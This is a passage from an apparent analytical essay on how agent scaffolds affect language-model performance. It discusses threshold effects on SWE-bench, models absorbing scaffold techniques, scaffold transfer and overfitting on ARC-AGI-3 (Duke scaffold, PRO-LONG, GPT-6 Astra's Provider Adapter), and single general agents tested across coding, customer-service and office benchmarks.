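Hu and colleagues suggest how the gains from scaffolds could both grow and shrink as models get stronger. In the DeepSeek series on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode barely helped the lowest-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They call this a "threshold effect". A model that is too weak can't use a complex scaffold properly, a somewhat better one can, and a strong one solves many of the tasks without it. If harder tasks require a stronger model at each of these stages, the same scaffold could be helping less on an easier benchmark as models improve, while just starting to help on a harder one.

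Some bookkeeping makes this more precise. Let p be the share of tasks that a model solves with the reference scaffold. Let q be the share of its failures that the new scaffold turns into successes, and r the share of its successes that the new scaffold turns into failures. Then

gain = (1 − p)q − pr

This equation holds for any two scaffolds. The threshold account adds that p and q are both low for weak models, and that q rises before p does as models get stronger. The percentages below are invented, with r set to zero.

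| Model | Easier tasks: solved / rescued | Gain | Harder tasks: solved / rescued | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 / 10 | 9 | 1 / 2 | 2 |
| Middling | 40 / 50 | 30 | 10 / 10 | 9 |
| Strong | 90 / 60 | 6 | 40 / 50 | 30 |

Testing only the middling and strong models would show the gain shrinking on the easier tasks and growing on the harder ones. The formula also shows how a useful scaffold can become harmful. If it rescues 60% of failures but spoils 5% of successes, a model that solves 97% of the tasks without it loses about 3 percentage points by using it.

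The DeepSeek results can't count as a test of the account, because the account came from them. They also leave some doubt about what "weak" means, since R1 may have lacked skill with tools more than general strength. In the minimal loop, R1 wrote about 17 times as much text per task as the next model, DeepSeek-V3, so it could reason at length. But in OpenCode, R1 made only 8 tool calls per task, while V3 made 35.

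Other results give the lower threshold some independent support. Haiku's performance collapsed in the scaffold with a separate planning phase. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the simpler CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. But the weaker models in Fan and colleagues' experiment benefited from a plan, so the threshold must also depend on the scaffold. Using a to-do list that stays in the prompt is much easier for a model than delegating work and judging the reports.

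Starace's other models fit the pattern reasonably well if we rank them by task performance rather than reputation. At Level 2, Opus scored 56% in ReAct with a gap of 28 points, Gemini about 69% with a gap of 17, and GPT-5.5 about 76% with a gap of 6. A low starting score leaves more room for a gain, but a reference scaffold that suits a model badly also inflates the gain. Opus may have struggled with ReAct's browser for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

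The top of the curve fits less well. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 33.7% of tasks in the minimal loop and 34.3% in OpenCode. The scaffold barely helped, even though the model still failed about two thirds of the tasks. It is likely that the model could already do most of what OpenCode would have helped with, and that its remaining failures had causes OpenCode didn't address, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. A different scaffold might still have raised the score, so it is misleading to say that the model no longer needed one.

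That possibility also makes the account hard to refute, because if the peak can move for each task and scaffold, someone can fit a curve to almost any results afterwards. Even then, a single scale of strength can't explain why Terra and Muse Wonder differ so much, or why Opus 4.8's native scaffold helped on one kind of coding and hurt on another.

A stricter test would take tasks that both a weaker and a stronger model repeatedly fail in the minimal scaffold, then compare how many each model solves in the complex scaffold. Using the same tasks for both models avoids a ceiling effect and the problem that a stronger model's failures are usually the harder tasks. The threshold account predicts that the stronger model will solve more. It also predicts that OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench will shrink once models do well there in the minimal scaffold.

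### How a model absorbs a scaffold

ProgramBench is both harder and newer than ordinary bug repair. Hu and colleagues point out that the industry has worked on bug repair for years, so developers may have trained their models for it specifically. A scaffold could lose its value on bug repair because models have learned to do what the scaffold did. ProgramBench results can't separate this explanation from difficulty. Tests on easy but unfamiliar tasks could, because a strong model should gain little from a scaffold there if difficulty is the explanation, and more if lack of training is.

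This process, absorption, can begin with nothing more than a prompting trick. Suppose that a model solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems when asked directly, and 45% when the prompt tells it to write out its reasoning first. Developers run the prompted model on 10,000 problems with known answers and keep the 4,500 or so transcripts that reach the right answer. They remove the special instruction from these transcripts and train the model to produce the same reasoning in response to the bare question. If the training works, the model reasons without being told to and might solve 45% of new problems when asked directly. The trick would then add nothing, although it was the source of the improvement. (These figures are also invented.)

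The history of chain-of-thought prompting follows this sequence quite closely. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. This raised the score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from about 18% to 57% on school mathematics problems. Small models got no benefit and sometimes did worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. In the same year, *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, added the training stage. It had a model generate reasoning, trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process with the improved model.

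In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI has not published the full method, so o1 is better evidence that absorption happened than of how it happened. Together, these cases cover every stage of the threshold account. A technique that was useless to small models gave large ones a big advantage and then became part of how models work by default.

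Medprompt shows that a model can do one part of a scaffold's work itself while another part of the scaffold remains useful. Microsoft researchers built Medprompt in 2023 to answer medical exam questions with GPT-4. For each new question, it found similar solved questions and showed them to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and chose the most common answer. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored about 90% on a set of US medical licensing questions, higher than models trained specifically for medicine.

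A year later, in *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues found that an early version of o1 without any special prompting generally beat GPT-4 with Medprompt. The model could now do the reasoning itself, and adding solved examples to the prompt lowered its score. Taking a vote over several answers could still help, though at considerable cost, because it adds computation to whatever the model can already do. The comparison can't show how much of the change came from training the model to do what the scaffold did, since o1 differed from GPT-4 in many other ways. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model, include successful scaffold runs in the training data for only one, and then compare how much the scaffold still helped each.

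Guo and colleagues describe the same process in agents. Developers now train models in planning, tool use, verification and error recovery by letting them practise in interactive environments. As with the mathematics problems, this works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A good verifier also makes repeated sampling and retries more effective, so the tasks where scaffolds most easily raise scores are often those where developers can most easily produce training data. Scaffolding gains on those tasks may be among the first to disappear.

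Absorption also changes how to interpret the experiments that switched extended reasoning off, because they partly measured how much a scaffold helps a model that can't use an ability it has already absorbed. Running the same model with reasoning on and off, each time with and without a planner, would show how much of the planner's work the model now does itself. If the planner helps only when reasoning is off, the model has absorbed its function. If the planner helps equally in both cases, it does something that reasoning doesn't replace.

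### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, in The Quantum Insider, the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that wasn't publicly available. This one result doesn't show that scaffolds matter most for the strongest models on the hardest problems.

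The proof shows that this model could solve the problem with this scaffold, which sets a lower bound on what the model can do with a suitable scaffold. It also shows that a frontier AI company still found a research system worth building, which is slight evidence against the idea that scaffolding is only for weak models.

Without a run of the model alone, nobody can tell how much the scaffold helped, if at all. The model might have found the same proof in a minimal loop, given a proof checker and three days. It might also have stopped after an hour, in which case the system's main contribution could have been to keep it running. If a weaker public model could have succeeded in the same system, the scaffold would account for much more of the result.

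To find out, Physical Superintelligence or Anthropic could run the unreleased model in a minimal loop with the same tools and budget, and run an older model in the full system. Each combination would need several attempts. The comparison would need model versions trained before November 2026, with no web access, so that they could not have seen the published proof. This would measure the gain on only one theorem. Testing on a set of open problems, chosen before anyone knew which the system could solve, would show whether the scaffold helps with mathematical research more generally.

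## Whether a hand-built scaffold works on unseen tasks: the ARC-AGI-3 evidence

The experiments on stronger models mostly kept the tasks fixed and changed the model. To measure how much a scaffold reduces generality, researchers have to change the tasks instead and run the scaffold on ones its designer never saw. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games, suits this test because every game has its own rules and most of the games are secret. Some scaffolds have greatly raised scores on it, but they contain very different kinds of software, which affects how far the gains are likely to carry over to other work.

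### The games and the score

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. In ft09, for example, clicking a tile changes its colour, and small patterned tiles show which neighbours must match. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two members of the public finished it on their first encounter.

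ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private because the companies' servers have to process them. It keeps the other 55 for its competition.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that people needed on their first try. Let h be the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among people who completed it, and let a be the system's count. Then

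level score = min((h/a)², 1.15)

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Exploratory actions count, so a system that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, because they don't change the game.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. Unfinished levels score zero. A system that matches the baseline on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%, on that game. The benchmark score is the average of these scores over all games, not the share of games won. A system could finish every level using twice as many actions as people and still score only 25%.

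### The test of March 2026

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds with three public games in view: ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers couldn't access at the time. A team at Duke University had built one that let the model run Python code over the record of its earlier actions. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the Duke scaffold, both with Claude Opus 4.6:

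| Game | No scaffold | Duke scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| TR87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By ARC Prize's own account, both games in the table were new to the scaffold's designers. The scaffold succeeded almost completely on one and failed completely on the other. ARC Prize nevertheless concluded that, for scaffolds engineered like this one, "performance on seen environments does not translate to unseen environments". The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise described TR87 as a known environment, but TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked with.

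Solving TR87 wasn't trivial, either. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 6 of 12 people solved it, whereas all 10 who tried another game, r11l, did.

Two selected games can't show how often the scaffold transfers. Scores for all 22 unseen games, with and without the scaffold, would have shown this. As a rough clue, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a coding agent by the same Duke team at 50.2% on the whole public set. Even if that agent scored 100% on its three development games, it would have averaged about 43% on the other 22. The team reported the score itself, and the agent may differ somewhat from the version in ARC Prize's test. Still, an average of 43% would mean substantial transfer, at a time when the best official score on the private games was 0.50%.

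The zero on BP35 may mean that the scaffold lacked something the game requires, or that Opus 4.6 was too weak to use the scaffold there. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but later runs with a stronger model help distinguish between them.

### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize calls it task-specific overfitting when a system is scored on the same public games that were used to design or train it. The scaffold that replays recorded human moves is the extreme case. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training a model on many imitations of them or by building suitable strategies into a scaffold. A system prepared this way might do well on secret games and be no better at anything else.

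Testing on unseen games detects only the first kind. A result from the benchmark's 2025 preview shows why. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a scaffold-like search program with no language model. The program divided the screen into coloured shapes, clicked the ones most likely to be buttons first, and kept a map of every state it had reached. In full-length runs it solved a median of 14 levels on the three public games and 16 on the three private ones. An entry based on GPT-4.1 solved 5 private levels.

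The search program shows no sign of task-specific overfitting. But it depends on features that the games share, such as a fully visible state and actions that always have the same effect, and it could take up to 96,000 steps per game. It would not work for repairing software or booking a flight, and it would do poorly under the current scoring, which penalises exhaustive search.

The success on TR87 is therefore evidence that the Duke scaffold was not fitted only to its three development games. Only tests outside the benchmark can show whether it was fitted to ARC-AGI-3 as a whole.

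ARC Prize set up two leaderboards to deal with both kinds of overfitting. The official one reports results on the semi-private games, with the same short prompt for every model, no tools and no scaffold prepared for the benchmark. The community leaderboard accepts such scaffolds, but its ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the public games. ARC Prize doesn't normally check these scores and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

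### What the Duke scaffold supplies

ARC Prize attributed the jump on TR87 to "the right handcrafted strategy", but the Duke team's design contains very little strategy. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version by the same team. Its software appends every action, the model's summarised plan and the resulting board to a log file, which the model can search with ordinary text tools or Python. The prompt is about 30 lines long, and there are no subagents.

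Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with a coding agent that had the same tools but no log. The log raised the average score on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. They also removed tools from PRO-LONG to find out which ones mattered, using GPT-5.5:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0 |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1 |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2 |
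| Log, plus text search and Python | 38.3 |
| Log, all tools | 41.2 |

A complete record helped little when the model could only read it. Most of the gain appeared when the model could also write code to analyse the record, for instance to find every action that changed the score or to check whether a proposed rule explained all the boards so far.

The gain also depended on the game. Both agents did well on games where the current board reveals most of the rules. On m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, and the agent without it averaged 34.2%. In the successful runs, the model wrote its own simulation of the maze, which neither the prompt nor the tools had suggested, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves.

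PRO-LONG also helped outside the benchmark, in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. Fox and colleagues let each agent play the same dungeon five times in a row, and PRO-LONG kept its log from game to game. The progress score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would win. PRO-LONG raised GPT-5.6's average best score over the five games from 13.5% to 24.5%, and Kimi K3's from 5.1% to 11.3%. The log helped only modestly in the first game, when there was no earlier experience to consult. This is good evidence that the design isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3, although NetHack is also a turn-based game on a grid and very different from most office work.

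Despite the earlier failure on BP35, later runs suggest that a similar scaffold could make progress on the game with a stronger model and enough actions. With Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG averaged 97.4% on the public games, counting the better of two runs where Fox and colleagues repeated a game. Even if it scored 100% on the other 24 games, it must have scored at least 35% on BP35 to reach that average. BP35 accounted for $298 of the roughly $1,500 that the first set of runs cost. However, Fable 5 came out after the games became public, so its training may have helped.

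More detailed guidance added little. The scaffold in Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) has a prompt of about 600 lines instructing the model to write and keep updating a simulator of each game. Rodionov developed it mostly on one game, ls20, but it contains no game-specific rules. Under the same limit of 500 actions, it scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 in one run per game, about four points more than PRO-LONG's average over five runs, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. The instruction to build a simulator may have helped a little, but the model achieved most of that score with a log and a programming language.

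Similar scaffolds have also done well on private games. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) describes the approach as similar to the Duke scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Provider Adapter

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, where the test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported the effect of keeping the model's reasoning between requests and using context compaction, two settings the company already used in ChatGPT and Codex. Together they tripled the score on the public games, to 38.3%, and cut the model's text output to a sixth.

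Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he was willing to allow general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under two conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize repeated both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

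| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousands) | Adapter cost ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, and cost less at every setting. In games that Astra solved under both conditions, the Adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

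For example, the model might work out on its fortieth action in ft09 that one control changes three tiles. With the Standard harness, it has to write that down in its notes or work it out again later. If the notes are incomplete or slightly wrong, the error affects every later move. The Adapter keeps the reasoning behind the discovery, so the model can build on it.

Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet the Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that increase presumably came from keeping more of the conversation itself. Testing with each feature switched on separately would show how much each contributes.

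The Adapter contains no advice on exploring, no code for reading the grid and no strategy for any game. OpenAI developed the Adapter's features for long conversations and coding, and the gain appeared on non-public games, so a designer's knowledge of the games can't explain it. Like the Adapter, the Duke scaffold mainly preserves what has happened, but it also supplies a Python interpreter, and its designers built it with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

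ARC Prize still reports Standard results because it wants to compare all models through the same simple interface. But the Adapter seems fairer by ARC Prize's own comparison with a person who walks into a test centre, because someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute earlier.

A scaffold like the Adapter should add nothing when a task fits into a single request, because there is no earlier reasoning to preserve. The gain is general in the sense that it should appear on any task that requires many dependent steps, whatever the subject.

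The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra leads by 62.7% to 7.8%, so the model itself still improved greatly. Part of that improvement might come from training on similar games, which would be domain-specific overfitting inside the model, but we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI trained on such games.

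Other companies' models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The table doesn't list the harness used for each score, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress came from better models. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82%.

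### Scaffolds that the model writes during a game

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For each game, the model wrote its own tools, such as programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened.

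These programs amount to a task-specific scaffold, and the patrol program would probably be useless in a game without patrols. But like the tools that Rodionov's agent writes for itself, they don't make the whole system less general, because PRO-LONG's designers supplied only the log and the means to search it and run code, and these were the same for every game. The benchmark's score also partly reflects this work, unlike a human designer's preparation, because every action the model takes to discover the rules counts against it.

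Astra could apparently manage without such programs. It scored up to 99.9% in the official tests, where it had no code execution. It kept track of the games by recording positions, rules and planned moves in its notes, using a compact notation of its own. Weaker models may depend much more on writing and running a simulation.

Claude Opus 5 also scored 99.95% on the 25 public games with a scaffold based on PRO-LONG, according to *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit. Opus 5 completed every level and wrote 734 scripts along the way. Strands Agents compares this result with a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 without the scaffold, but that is the official score on the semi-private games, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Because the two scores come from different sets of games, the 70-point difference does not show how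 much the scaffold improved performance.

The change of games could bias the comparison in either direction. In April, ARC Prize described the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but in its current testing policy, it expects a system to score higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

High scores on the public games also don't demonstrate transfer, because scaffold designers can study those games and newer models may have seen them in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tried to reduce the second problem by hiding the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers. A model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves, so the paper treats its near-perfect results only as saturation of the public set.

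### A controlled test on held-out games

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measured transfer more carefully by hiding 20 of the public games from the designers, which here were models. They tested each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times. Every model wrote a reusable scaffold for itself, received records of its play on five development games, and revised the scaffold twice. No human edited the code or gave advice between versions.

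| | Five development games | 20 held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first version | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Change after two revisions | +8.4 | +2.8 |

The first versions did about equally well on both sets of games. Revision then helped three times as much on the games the models had studied as on the held-out games. The average gain on the held-out games has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the true benefit there could be zero. Of the 27 scaffolds, 15 improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse.

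Part of the problem was that the models never kept an earlier version, even when their revisions had done harm. When Lehmann and Vahdati chose the version of each scaffold with the best score on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. They settled on this rule after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test.

Models designed the scaffolds in these results, and skilled people might be better at recognising which lessons apply to other games. Scaffolds built under human direction have scored 100% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which shows that much better designs exist. But those scores don't measure transfer to unseen games, so they can't show whether people overfit less than models do.

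Revising a scaffold during a game seems to work better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on the same public games when Claude Opus 4.8 could update its memory, with or without its skills and tools, while it played. Successive levels of one game share most of their rules, so a tool written for the third level will often work on the fourth. But a revision based on five games has to help with a sixth that may have almost nothing in common with them.

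## How one unchanged agent performs across different environments

The ARC-AGI-3 games share one format, so a scaffold that works on the secret games may still be fitted to the benchmark as a whole. A broader test runs one unchanged agent on tasks as different as repairing code and handling customer requests, and measures how far it falls behind systems built for each task.

### Six benchmarks through one protocol

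Exgentic is an open framework for running such tests. Benchmarks differ in how they present tasks and accept answers, which is one reason why so many have their own scaffolds. Exgentic translates each benchmark into a common form with three parts: the task, the context (what the agent should know, such as a company's refund rules) and the actions the agent may take. Each scaffold then receives these parts in the format it normally uses. According to the Exgentic team's *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, the tests cover six existing benchmarks in coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. The team ran five scaffolds with five models and didn't tune any of them for a benchmark. These were the five best combinations:

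| Scaffold | Model | Average success (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | $8.03 |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66 | $4.39 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | $0.66 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | $3.78 |

In these rows, the scaffold seems to matter more than the model. Opus 4.5 gains 11 points from the best scaffold, while replacing Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro in the plainest scaffold changes only the cost. But the top five include no combination that used GPT-5.2 or either of the two open-weight models, and the open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 18 to 29 points on average. Across the full results, the team calls the choice of model the dominant factor. The paper behind the leaderboard, by Bandel and colleagues, has a second version from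 May 2026. According to Rodionov's summary of that version, the model explains more of the variation than the scaffold among closed models, although the scaffold still makes a difference for any one model.

The team also compared the best result from a general agent on each benchmark with the top entry on that benchmark's leaderboard. On most of the six, the general agent matched or beat the specialised system. This comparison probably favours the general agents somewhat, because the team could pick the best of many combinations for each benchmark. Someone choosing one agent for all six would do a little worse. The specialised entries may also have used older models.

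Tool shortlisting, which narrows a long list of tools to those relevant to the task, improved results with every model tested and made some combinations work that otherwise failed. An agent that must handle many kinds of tasks needs a wide range of tools, but a long list can itself hurt its performance.

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops when a model has to work out which tools it needs. They tested ten models on tasks from seven benchmarks, both with only the tools meant for that kind of task and with the tools for every kind of task at once. Average scores were 7% to 31% lower with the full set of tools. GPT-5 dropped from 60.9 to 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 48.4 to 45.0, so most of GPT-5's lead depended on someone having chosen its tools in advance.

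Extra tools sometimes helped. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both web-search benchmarks, and Li and colleagues attribute such gains to models using tools from other domains. In one case, a model looked up a piece of software in the catalogue that hosted it and found details that web searches had missed. The average losses don't show whether the harm came mainly from models confusing the extra tools or from the longer prompt needed to describe them. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

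### A few general tools

Another way to avoid a long list is to supply a few versatile tools. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the coding agent OpenHands web search, a browser that shows the model screenshots, and a viewer for files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. They ran the resulting agent, OpenHands-Versa, unchanged on three benchmarks: GAIA, a version of SWE-bench with visual bugs in JavaScript projects, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm.

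With Claude Sonnet 4, it beat the best reproducible specialist on each benchmark, by 1.3 points on GAIA and about 9 on each of the other two. Most of those specialists ran on older or different models, so the margins say little about scaffolds. The comparison with the original OpenHands is more informative, because both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Benchmark | OpenHands (%) | OpenHands-Versa (%) |
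|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37.2 | 51.2 |
| Visual bug repair | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| TheAgentCompany (fully solved) | 26.3 | 30.9 |

In this case, the new tools made a specialised agent more general, adding 14 points on GAIA with almost no loss in bug-repair performance.

Soni and colleagues also tested OWL, a team of agents with special tools for searching Wikipedia and archived web pages, which did well on GAIA. On TheAgentCompany, OWL fully solved only 4% of the tasks, against 33% for OpenHands-Versa. They conclude that OWL doesn't generalise, but much of the gap probably comes from the models. OWL used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and an early version of OpenHands with GPT-4o solved only 8.6%.

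By 2026 the set of general tools could be even smaller. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on 729 tasks in three business software systems. One agent had a catalogue of ready-made tools for each system, one clicked through the web pages, and one had only a terminal and a file system and wrote its own requests to the software. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with ready-made tools succeeded on 39% of the tasks, the web agent on 80% and the terminal agent on 79%. The terminal agent cost $1.22 per task and the web agent $3.97.

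The catalogue agent failed mainly because its catalogues lacked tools that the tasks required. Asked to order an iPad, it found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. The terminal agent first sent badly formatted requests to the wrong addresses, then corrected them and placed the order. More tools didn't guarantee better coverage. With GPT-5.4, the catalogue agent scored 18.5% on ServiceNow, where it had 83 narrow tools, and 62.8% on ERPNext, where it had 7 generic tools for reading and changing any record. Bechard and colleagues deliberately used public catalogues unmodified, so a company that wrote its own could expect better results.

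*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised tools more fairly. The team, mostly at Microsoft, wrote 60 tools to cover the services and files in TheAgentCompany and compared them with a bare shell. They also used APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with its own 20 tools.

| Benchmark and model | Specialised tools | Shell | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
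| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 45.5 |

The shell performed best in every environment and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding the specialised tools to it made no detectable difference. Neither did letting the model save tools it had written and use them on later tasks, although the model did reuse some. The shell's advantage was much smaller on APEX-Agents, where professional judgement probably matters more than how the agent reaches files and services.

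With the shell, Opus 4.8 fully solved 50.6% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, compared with 33% for OpenHands-Versa a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mak and colleagues repaired faults in the benchmark's simulated coworkers. But the 2025 finding has held up, in that a current model performs no worse on these tasks without specialised tools. A company may still need specialised tools for security, since a shell can run any command.

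### One instruction, three environments

Tools are only part of a scaffold, and Rodionov tested how far the other parts can stay general. The agent consists of Codex and a small control program, and it runs unchanged in every environment. The program points Codex to a description of the environment. If Codex stops before the task is over, the program prompts it to keep working and suggests rereading the description. Rodionov tested the agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 106 text-based labyrinths from AGI Maze, where the player has to find a treasure and leave in as few moves as possible.

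Two versions of the agent differ in one instruction. Under "Baseline," Codex must continue until it has completed the task. Under "Stop-and-report," it must continue as long as it can proceed confidently, and otherwise stop and report the problem before doing anything else. Nobody reads the report, and the control program answers with the same standard reminder every time.

The ARC-AGI-3 results below also include two agents designed for those games. Brackets show token use in millions, with each output token counted as six new input tokens.

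| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

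Stop-and-report raised the average score in every row, by 1.37 to 7.29 points. Each average covers three runs, which vary a good deal. GPT-5.5 at high effort was the only row in which every Stop-and-report run beat every Baseline run.

Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the labyrinths are a better test of whether it helps beyond that benchmark. In the labyrinths, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered it by 0.20 in the eighth. It also increased token use by 7% to 40%. On Terminal-Bench, the score changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, or one or two tasks in either direction. The instruction therefore seems to help somewhat in games and do little for command-line work, where the unchanged agent already solved 84% to 87% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

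The specialised agent is an updated version of an agent Rodionov built earlier for ARC-AGI-3, and the general agent is a simplified descendant of it. The specialised agent files observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and restarts the game itself after a loss. It contains no rules or solutions for any game, yet it beat Stop-and-report by 7 to 19 points, and its worst run was better than the best Stop-and-report run in every row. That gap is a reasonable estimate of how much the general agent loses here by not being tailored to the format of the games.

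The gap is smallest with the strongest model, but that model also has the least room for improvement. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent gained 28% of the points that Stop-and-report had missed. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it gained 76%. By that measure, the tailoring didn't become less useful as the model improved. It could also substitute for a newer model. At extra high effort, GPT-5.5 in the specialised agent scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in Baseline, but used almost four times as many weighted tokens.

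### Having information and using it

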